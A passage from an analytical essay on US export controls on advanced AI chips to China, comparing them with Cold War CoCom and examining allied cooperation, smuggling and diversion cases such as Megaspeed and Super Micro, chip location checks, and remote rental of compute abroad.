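From 1949 to 1994, Western governments also had a joint system for avoiding this problem, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, later, Australia. CoCom had no treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris and negotiated lists of technologies, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for China.

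According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists were narrow. But members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s these numbered in the thousands each year. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

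CoCom's best-known failure involved submarine propellers. In 1987, American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had more sophisticated propellers than any the Soviet Union had made before. The new propellers were quieter, so NATO had more trouble tracking the submarines. Investigators traced the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the machines to the Soviets in breach of CoCom's rules.

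Toshiba had turned the Soviets down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already breaking the rules to sell them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales, saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, détente had been in vogue at the time, and CoCom "did not work very well". A company that holds back while its competitors sell loses the business without denying the buyer anything, so one breach made the next easier to justify.

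CoCom's effect is hard to estimate. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted strict controls, so it had reason to find both that they mattered and that technology was getting past them. Lind and Mastanduno think that the failings of the Soviet economy held back its technology more than CoCom did.

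CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much weaker. It has 42 members, including Russia, and each decides for itself what to sell. When the United States wanted allied controls on chip technology for China, it had to negotiate with one government at a time.

### Satellites without American parts

A foreign company can also avoid American export controls by leaving out American parts. European satellite makers tried this after 1999, when the United States put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. Congress had ordered the change after two American companies, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China work out why rockets carrying their satellites had failed.

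American satellites could then no longer use cheap Chinese rockets, and their makers also lost customers outside China as a result. Eui Koh, the president of the satellite operator ProtoStar Asia, told Via Satellite (*ITAR*, 2008) that the rule might sway Asian operators toward European manufacturers. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, the European operator Eutelsat booked a Chinese rocket for a satellite with no American components, and China's launch bid was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors.

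The French company Alcatel Space started marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite parts, also told Via Satellite that it had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licensing delays were "unacceptable".

The American share of the world market in satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Lind and Mastanduno cite this fall as evidence that controls on foreign products lead companies to design out American technology. The Space Review, using a different measure, reports that the share fell from 83% to 50%. In a government survey of 202 space companies, respondents blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of the American space industry's revenue.

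Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that the rules had much less to do with the fall in the American share of satellite revenue. The industry's statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Some of the satellites counted in 2002–05 were therefore ordered before the rules changed or soon afterward. The dot-com crash and the recession of 2001 also hurt American satellite companies badly. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, higher than before 1999, while ITAR still applied.

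The State Department discovered that the most profitable of the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, the Spacebus 4000, had contained American parts all along. Several American suppliers had not obtained the licenses they needed. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had scrapped the whole line.

Hoffner concedes that the American share might have risen higher without ITAR, so the recovery doesn't prove that the rules had no effect on it. The Spacebus case is stronger evidence, because its maker had a strong commercial reason to remove every American part and marketed the satellites as free of them, yet failed to remove them all. Removing American technology from an advanced chip factory would be harder, because that technology is in the machines and design software as well as in the product.

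### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it had no matching agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. Chinese companies could not get ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. They could still buy its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength, and they stocked up before the allied governments announced their own restrictions in 2023. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC increased its imports of DUV machines and used them to make 7-nanometer chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B. (The number is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer. TSMC had reached 3 nanometers.)

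Sales by companies outside the United States seem to have grown with earlier restrictions too. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined 6,372 suppliers of Chinese companies, about 600 of which sold to firms on US control lists. When the United States listed a Chinese firm, the revenue of the firm's non-American suppliers rose relative to that of comparable companies. The increase was larger for suppliers in US-allied countries, which are more likely to make products similar to the American ones.

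The study gives ASML as an example, but the study's revenue estimates cover many industries and include sales to customers outside China. The estimates are consistent with Chinese firms replacing American suppliers with others, but don't show how much ASML or any Japanese toolmaker gained. Comparing the toolmakers' total sales to China before and after 2023 would also be an imperfect test, because those totals combine machines that the new rules cover with older ones that remained legal, and Chinese chipmakers were also buying equipment for ordinary chips.

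The 2023 agreements narrowed this route but did not settle what the allies would restrict. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress". When Washington criticized ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government declined to get involved. Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals, one of its major exports to China.

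The United States also extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment. In October 2023 it claimed control over advanced lithography equipment with any American content. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list and extended its claim to some foreign tools made in plants whose equipment contains even one American chip. These rules give the United States a way to block sales that an ally would allow, but using them could cause another dispute like the one over the pipeline.

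Delays in getting other supplier countries to join a restriction matter more for chipmaking tools than they did for grain. Soviet livestock ate the Argentine corn within a year or so, and the Soviet Union had to buy more. A lithography machine that SMIC bought in early 2023 can keep printing chips for years. Governments can still make such machines less useful by cutting off service, and the second Trump administration has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining their equipment at Chinese plants. But a chipmaker that has had a machine for several years may have learned to maintain it.

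### Does a concentrated industry escape CoCom's problems?

Lind and Mastanduno's article appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in September 2025. It draws three lessons from CoCom:

- Control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect.
- The target country gets much of the technology anyway, and China is better than the Soviet Union was at putting it to use.
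- Controls cause quarrels among allies, and conditions for cooperation are worse now than they were then.

The last point has strong support. CoCom's members did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, but China does not directly threaten the Netherlands. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, and a similar arrangement would have given Chinese buyers less time to stock up.

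Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge one favorable condition in both periods, which is that the United States and its close allies control the advanced technology. But the chip industry is far more concentrated than the industries that CoCom tried to control. Several countries made milling machines in the 1980s, so Toshiba could point to French competitors. ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has no competitor to lose sales to, and the United States needs only the Dutch government's cooperation to stop a sale. If that government refused, however, the only control left would be whatever American law could impose on ASML directly.

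This advantage shrinks as the control list grows. Other equipment and chemicals have more than one supplier, and some of these suppliers earn a lot from ordinary Chinese chipmaking. The United States has widened its controls several times since 2022, as one would expect from CoCom's history, and much of the allied resistance is to these additions. Supplier concentration therefore makes a narrow control much more durable than CoCom was, but adds little to the durability of a broad one.

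Concentration also does not help against smuggling or against chips that China makes itself, both of which are central to Lind and Mastanduno's case that the controls are failing. But some of their evidence is that SMIC made the Ascend 910B on foreign machines, which Chinese firms had been able to stock up on because the allies were slow to join the controls. This is a good argument for getting allied agreement before announcing a control, but weaker evidence that a control with allied agreement would fail.

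Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal successor to CoCom because countries such as South Korea might refuse to join if they had to choose openly between the United States and China. Informal cooperation may keep more supplier countries involved, but it also lets each government decide when to act, which is how the gap of 2022–23 arose.

### What American suppliers lose

In a study revised in February 2025, Crosignani and colleagues examined whether American companies that lost Chinese customers because of restrictions found new ones. They matched the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions on US control lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers. They then compared American firms whose Chinese customers had been listed with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after it.

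American suppliers cut ties with the listed firms, as the government intended, but also with other Chinese customers. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese firms that were not on the lists and formed about 60–68% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared that more firms would be listed or that unlisted buyers would pass the goods to listed ones. Over the three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States, allied Asian countries or the European Union.

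These suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict in the 20 trading days after a listing, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar firms. The listed Chinese companies adapted more successfully by forming new relationships with domestic suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

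The $130 billion is a change in the companies' market value, not lost sales, and investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of more controls. The database counts relationships but not order sizes, so it would miss a supplier that sold more to existing customers. But the fall in revenue suggests that those customers did not make up the difference.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar result in another natural experiment, the 2014 US restrictions on sales to Russia. The affected American exporters became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, and they also exported less of other products and less to other countries. If they had easily redirected their goods, their sales elsewhere should have risen.

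*Back & Forth 5*, a reply from the think tank CSIS to one of the New York Fed authors, accepts that controls reduce American firms' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the greater danger is that a foreign company makes the sale instead and helps China develop products that later displace American ones. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation so far. This does not contradict the New York Fed result, because a company can lose revenue without cutting its research, at least for a while. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found that affected suppliers cut jobs but not investment.

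### Replacement customers when chips are scarce

The New York Fed result probably does not hold for Nvidia's best chips in late 2026. The study uses stock-market data from 2010 to 2022, before the current shortage, and covers a wide range of products. Some of the suppliers in it had presumably adapted their goods to particular Chinese customers, and most could not count on having other buyers waiting. Nvidia's forecast of rising revenue without China suggests that it can.

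The H20 is closer to the products in the study because it had few potential buyers outside China. A small maker of specialized chip equipment with a few large Chinese customers would also struggle to find other buyers, even in a boom.

The shortage also makes it harder for a foreign rival to replace Nvidia in China. A new chip designer would need foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and would have to outbid established companies for both. When the shortage ends, the loss of Chinese customers will hurt Nvidia more, and any rival outside American control will be able to get its chips made more easily. An estimate of the cost of chip controls based on 2026 would therefore be too low for a year without a shortage.

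### Chinese AI chips in third countries

China could become the alternative supplier if the United States blocks AI chip sales to other countries or makes buyers wait for licenses. In November 2026, the United States added license requirements for five countries, which gives buyers there a reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips.

Huawei meets some of the conditions for replacement better than others. It already has a product, and the Chinese government is unlikely to block its exports to help the United States. But each chip it exports is one fewer for Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Foreign buyers would also have to give up CUDA and accept a less powerful chip. Buyers who can still get Nvidia's chips have little reason to do that, but those whose US license applications are delayed have more reason to switch.

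The United States has tried to discourage such sales through its own law. In May 2025, it warned buyers everywhere that using Ascend chips violates US export controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that the warning threatened a fragile tariff truce with China. A foreign cloud company that also depends on Nvidia would take the warning seriously, regardless of its own government's view.

Chinese exports differ from the other cases because they would lower China's own leakage rate, unless Chinese firms rent the chips back. If Huawei sells a thousand Ascend chips to a Malaysian company, Malaysia has replaced some American chips, but China has a thousand fewer at home. The sale could still matter to Washington commercially, since customers who adapt their software to Ascend may not return to Nvidia.

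Announcements are a poor guide to how far Huawei has replaced Nvidia abroad. Huawei can easily make an offer to a foreign government, and a signed agreement may lead to a small trial or to nothing. Only chips delivered and running abroad count as replacement. Lind and Mastanduno's account of American efforts against Ascend gives no figures for such deliveries, and CSIS warns only that Chinese products could displace American ones abroad in the future. Both are reasons to watch Chinese exports, but neither is evidence that Huawei had replaced Nvidia on any significant scale outside China by late 2026.

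## Chips resold and smuggled through third countries

China has no foreign substitute for Nvidia's best chips, but Chinese companies still get some of them through diversion, usually by a middleman in a third country. Soviet buyers got American computers this way in the 1980s, and Russian arms makers have used the same method to get chips since 2022.

The final user pays more than the normal price and is usually beyond the reach of the restricting country's courts. The middleman earns the markup and takes most of the legal risk, because US export law also applies to foreign resellers of American goods. The original seller often risks little. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They may be several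 sales removed from that reseller, since Nvidia supplies server builders and a few large distributors, and the distributors supply small resellers scattered around the world.

### Soviet purchases through neutral countries

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral in the Cold War, did not belong to CoCom and traded with both blocs. A trading company there could order Western equipment for itself and resell it to a Soviet buyer. Some goods took longer routes. In November 1983, customs officers in Hamburg and the Swedish port of Helsingborg seized containers holding an American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. The computer had gone from the United States to a South African company controlled by Richard Müller, a West German dealer.

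Soviet intelligence organized much of this trade. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the KGB set up a special directorate in 1963 to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents on the task, who bribed customs officials and created dummy companies. A CIA official accused the Soviets of illegally acquiring "hundreds of millions of dollars" of equipment for designing and making microelectronics. The CIA's deputy director estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure does not measure diversion, because it includes stolen designs and information collected openly, and leaves out open breaches by CoCom members' own firms, such as the Toshiba sale.

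Under a 1985 US law, neutral countries that adopted controls similar to CoCom's could get the easier American licensing that CoCom members had. Their governments had little reason of their own to enforce American rules, but their companies wanted American technology. Austria had already tightened its trade law under American pressure.

### Russia's chip imports after February 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments stopped chip sales to Russia. Russia makes few advanced chips, and its weapons depend on foreign ones. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign components in 27 Russian military systems. Most of the components came from American companies.

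Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics that spring, so researchers have had to use other data. Some use mirror statistics, which are other countries' records of what they exported to Russia. These miss goods that exporters declare as bound for Kyrgyzstan but that go to Russia without stopping there. Others buy Russian customs records from commercial data firms. Those records can show the brand, seller and price of each shipment, though importers may have described the goods falsely.

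In a 2023 investigation, the newspaper Nikkei found customs records of 3,292 chip shipments to Russia, each worth at least $100,000, between the invasion of Ukraine and the end of 2022. About 70% contained American-branded chips, and three quarters of those came from Hong Kong or mainland China. Many of the sellers were small traders, some of them founded after the invasion.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses similar records to study a wider group of battlefield goods, including chips and communications equipment. Russia's imports of these goods fell steeply after the invasion and then recovered. From January to October 2023 they totaled about $8.8 billion, only 10% below their level before the sanctions.

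Central Asia and the Caucasus were another route to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) compared Western exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Exports of the sanctioned goods grew more, which suggests resale to Russia, because ordinary growth in local demand should have raised both. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also became transit points.

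Russia paid heavily for the recovery. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. The gap is probably too large to be explained by buyers switching to better models, which can also raise average prices.

Because prices rose, the dollar value of Russia's chip imports overstates how much of its supply recovered. For example, if the value of imports is 10% below its old level and prices have risen by half, Russia is importing only 60% as many chips as before (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

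Pressure on banks curbed exports to Russia more than pressure on individual traders did. A blacklisted trader can reopen under a new company name within weeks, but a bank that loses access to the dollar cannot. In December 2023, a US executive order threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates began to delay or refuse Russian payments. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment found in Chinese customs data that China's monthly exports to Russia of the goods Western governments consider most important for weapons fell from over $600 million in December 2023 to little more than $300 million the next spring. These figures include goods made by Chinese companies, so part of the trade was substitution rather than diversion.

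### How many AI chips reach China

Customs data are much less useful for AI chips. Smugglers don't declare the chips as AI chips when bringing them into China, and a shipment of servers to Malaysia looks the same in customs data whether or not the servers stay there. Estimates of smuggling therefore rely on court cases, press reports and sellers' accounts, and their ranges are wide.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 452,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips in 2026, about a sixth of ChinaTalk's total for China. The two estimates are compatible because ChinaTalk's includes all the smuggled chips China can access, not just those smuggled in one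 year.

Smuggling alone probably offsets a modest part of the controls' effect. If the controls have withheld 2.2 million H100-equivalents, as in one of the hypothetical cases above, 452,000 smuggled ones would replace 21% of them. If the controls have withheld 4.2 million, the share is 11%. Either share could easily be twice or half as large, because the amount smuggled is uncertain.

The premium on smuggled chips also varies. The Financial Times investigation that estimated $1 billion in chips were smuggled over three months of 2025 found that servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. China has enough of this hardware to support a repair trade. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialized in fixing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale there.

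### What prosecutors have proved, charged and alleged

Guilty pleas confirm that some smuggling has occurred. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

In a much larger case that has yet to reach trial, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026 with diverting servers made by Super Micro, an American company. According to Converge Digest, the men were a co-founder who sat on the board, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, with goods moving through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say about $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

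At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 GPUs. This one alleged scheme would then have moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024. If the charge is true, an estimate that low is hard to believe for 2025.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that he used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed, the Singaporean computing company, and for customers in China. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Super Micro had suspended dealings with Megaspeed in February 2025 over compliance concerns. The indictment alleges that Shao and others then gave false addresses for the servers, according to Free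 Malaysia Today's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* (2026). If so, the orders continued under other names after the suspension.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, denies wrongdoing. The US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) dates the American investigation to 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

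Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then been sent on to another country. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that the police could not settle this from companies' declarations in Singapore and needed records from other countries. They got little information from Super Micro, and little help with the company from the US authorities despite repeated requests. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and they barred her from returning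 to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

Malaysia's trade ministry has denied clearing Megaspeed and is checking whether anyone illegally re-exported chips. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centers.

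The United States put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. By then the case had become a political scandal because Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job over his ties to Alice Huang. ABC News reported that President Trump had suggested the Commerce Department may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. The delay was part of a wider pause in which BIS had barely added to the list since October 2025. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that a list loses value when it stops growing, because smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

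The listing is limited evidence of diversion. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any had occurred. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covers chips made abroad, because BIS left out a footnote that it often uses for this purpose. BIS replied that existing rules already cover all advanced AI chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS is probably right about AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule applies to them so broadly.

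An Entity List entry stops new sales but does not affect servers a company already has. Malaysia's response may therefore matter more. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia is advising data-center operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. If operators follow this advice, a company that keeps its chips in rented data-center space could lose the use of them.

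#### Singapore's prosecutions and the Thai allegation

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute a company that lies to a supplier about where servers are going. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with fraud and related offenses. In November it charged a fifth person, company director Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The charges are unproven. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that Singapore is also working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls. This resembles the bargain the neutral countries accepted in the 1980s.

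There is less evidence about Thailand. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that in May 2026, US authorities publicly identified a Bangkok company with links to Thailand's national AI program. They alleged that it had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Fulcrum mentions no charges against the company. Adding the alleged sums to the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case could count some servers twice, because both concern servers passing through Southeast Asia.

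Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. Fulcrum considers Thailand more exposed. It also doubts that several of the region's regulators have the staff and expertise to trace a data-center company's owners through holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands.

### Why valuable servers are easier to track but still attract smugglers

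Chipmakers sell more than a trillion chips a year, and no manufacturer knows where each one ends up. Many of the chips in Russian missiles and drones are ordinary parts that cost a few dollars, also go into cars and washing machines, and are small enough that thousands fit in a suitcase.

An AI server is far easier to track. It typically holds eight GPUs, weighs over 100 kilograms, costs several hundred thousand dollars and comes from a small number of makers, who record its serial number. It is of little use outside a building with plenty of power and cooling. Each advanced GPU also contains a unique cryptographic key that can authenticate it over a network. Because the payments are large, the pressure on banks that slowed Russia's imports could work at least as well here, although nobody has tried it on the same scale.

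A high price makes a server worth smuggling as well as tracking. If a server costs $300,000 and sells in China for 50% more, the smuggler has $150,000 to pay for front companies, forged papers and dummy equipment and still make a profit. Someone who buys chips for $10 and sells them to Russia for $20 would have to sell 15,000 of them to get the same margin. A single smuggling order may include hundreds of servers.

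Tracking also has to happen before a server enters China, because the restricting country cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data center and a conviction two years later does not bring the chips back. A good tracking system would mainly help by making buyers and their middlemen expect to lose access to future chips.

### What checks on exported chips can establish

Avellar and Grunewald review checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They rate how reliably each check would catch state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional brokers. The ratings are their own judgments, not test results.

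| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Who bought and received the chips on paper | Forgery | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Cost, replicas | High |
| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return request | That a particular chip is close to where it should be | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High |
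| Response delay | That a running chip is within a certain distance | Blind to chips in transit or storage | High |
| Customer screening | Who owns the buyer at the time of sale | Hidden owners | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | Whether the declared use fits the business | Plausible front companies | Low |
| Cloud audit | How much compute each customer received | Customers can split work among providers | Medium |

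#### Location

The high rating for on-site inspections should be much lower if inspectors only read serial numbers. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number labels after the real servers had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald respond that inspectors should check that the equipment runs and examine its labels for tampering.

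In a random return request, an inspector picks a serial number and gives the owner a day or two to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would add little to normal maintenance, since the operators in one study of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

Inspecting a small sample of chips can reveal large-scale diversion. If a fifth of a data center's chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%. A company could therefore divert a few chips from each shipment for years without being noticed, but it would run a serious risk of being caught if it sent whole shipments to China. These calculations assume that BIS knows which chips the company should have. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry to provide this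 information, which would need foreign governments' cooperation to cover chips resold abroad.

Location checks based on response delay rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in ordinary optical fiber, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, could answer in a millisecond or two.

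Slowing the replies can obscure where a chip is but cannot make a distant chip look close. Avellar and Grunewald identify more serious weaknesses. Data takes indirect routes through real networks, so a test has to allow extra time, which a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could exploit. Someone who took control of the trusted server could falsify the measurements. The check also works only when the chip is running and online, so a server that disappears on the way to its data center never replies. Investigators would still learn something from the missing reply if a registry showed that one was due.

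Location verification is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. In late November 2026 it was on course to become part of the annual defense legislation.

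#### End users and end uses

Screening a customer before the sale can reveal a Chinese parent company or a link to a firm on the Entity List. It is only as reliable as the ownership records it uses, and it cannot detect what the customer does later. The Shao indictment describes a kind of buyer that ordinary screening misses, a separate company ordering for one the seller has already turned away. A seller might still notice that a little-known electronics firm wants far more servers than its business could use.

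Checks on end use are the weakest. An exporter can compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, but a front company can choose one that explains the order. Auditing a cloud company's logs and bills would show how much compute each customer received, but not what the customer did with it. A customer could also stay below any limit by splitting its work among several providers.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining cheap, continuous checks with occasional inspections. They cite Iraq's secret nuclear program in the 1980s as a warning, since international inspectors missed it partly because they concentrated on known facilities. Inspections of AI chips could fail the same way if they covered only the data centers that companies declare.

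Even perfect location checks would not detect remote access, which the November 2026 rule targets, because servers rented remotely can stay in Malaysia and pass every check.

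## Renting computation abroad instead of importing chips

A company in Beijing can rent GPUs in Malaysia without importing any chips. Its engineers log in over the internet, copy their training data onto the operator's storage and start a training run. Over the following weeks, the GPUs process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The engineers then download the weights and run the model wherever they like. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

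The distance to a foreign data center is hardly a problem. The heavy traffic in a training run goes between GPUs in the same building, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second on the connection to Beijing affects only the engineers typing commands. Running a finished model for users is a little more sensitive to distance, but a chatbot takes seconds to generate an answer, so the delay adds little to the wait.

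US export controls covered moving chips but not using them remotely. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian operator could therefore import GPUs without a license and rent them to a Chinese company that could not have bought them. The trained model could also leave Malaysia freely. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control on some model weights, but BIS never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

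Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that renting computation abroad gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to ABC News. His bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access is China's largest source of compute, at just over a million H100-equivalents.

### Renting, owning and moving

A Chinese company that wants computing power abroad can rent it from a foreign operator, have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips, or move its headquarters out of China. US law treats these three arrangements very differently, even though engineers may do the same work on the same GPUs in each.

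| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | US license before 19 November 2026 | US license since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign operator | The operator | Not for the rental | Needed above a size threshold |
| Foreign subsidiary | The Chinese company | Needed since November 2023 | Still needed |
| Moved headquarters | The relocated company | Depended on where the chips were going | The same, with five more countries covered |

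Renting is the quickest option and needs the least money up front, but the operator controls the machines and can end the contract. A subsidiary has more control over its hardware, but BIS reviews its license applications with a presumption of denial, a policy it restated in the Federal Register in January 2026. Moving the headquarters removes the Chinese parent that triggers the license requirement, provided the ultimate ownership moves too.

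### Hard drives in suitcases

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where the engineers planned to train a model to take home.

Flying data abroad can be faster than uploading it, since a one-gigabit-per-second line needs more than a week to transfer 80 terabytes. A company that regularly rents computation abroad could get a faster line or keep its data there, so the suitcases were convenient but not essential to the scheme.

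### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

In March 2026 the same newspaper reported a much larger plan. According to Reuters's summary of the report, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 GPUs, making about 36,000 B200 chips in total. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted it for research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

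Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and that Nvidia considered the arrangement legal if the cluster complied with US export controls. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also discussing chip capacity in Indonesia. These reports describe a plan and do not establish that Aolani installed all 36,000 chips.

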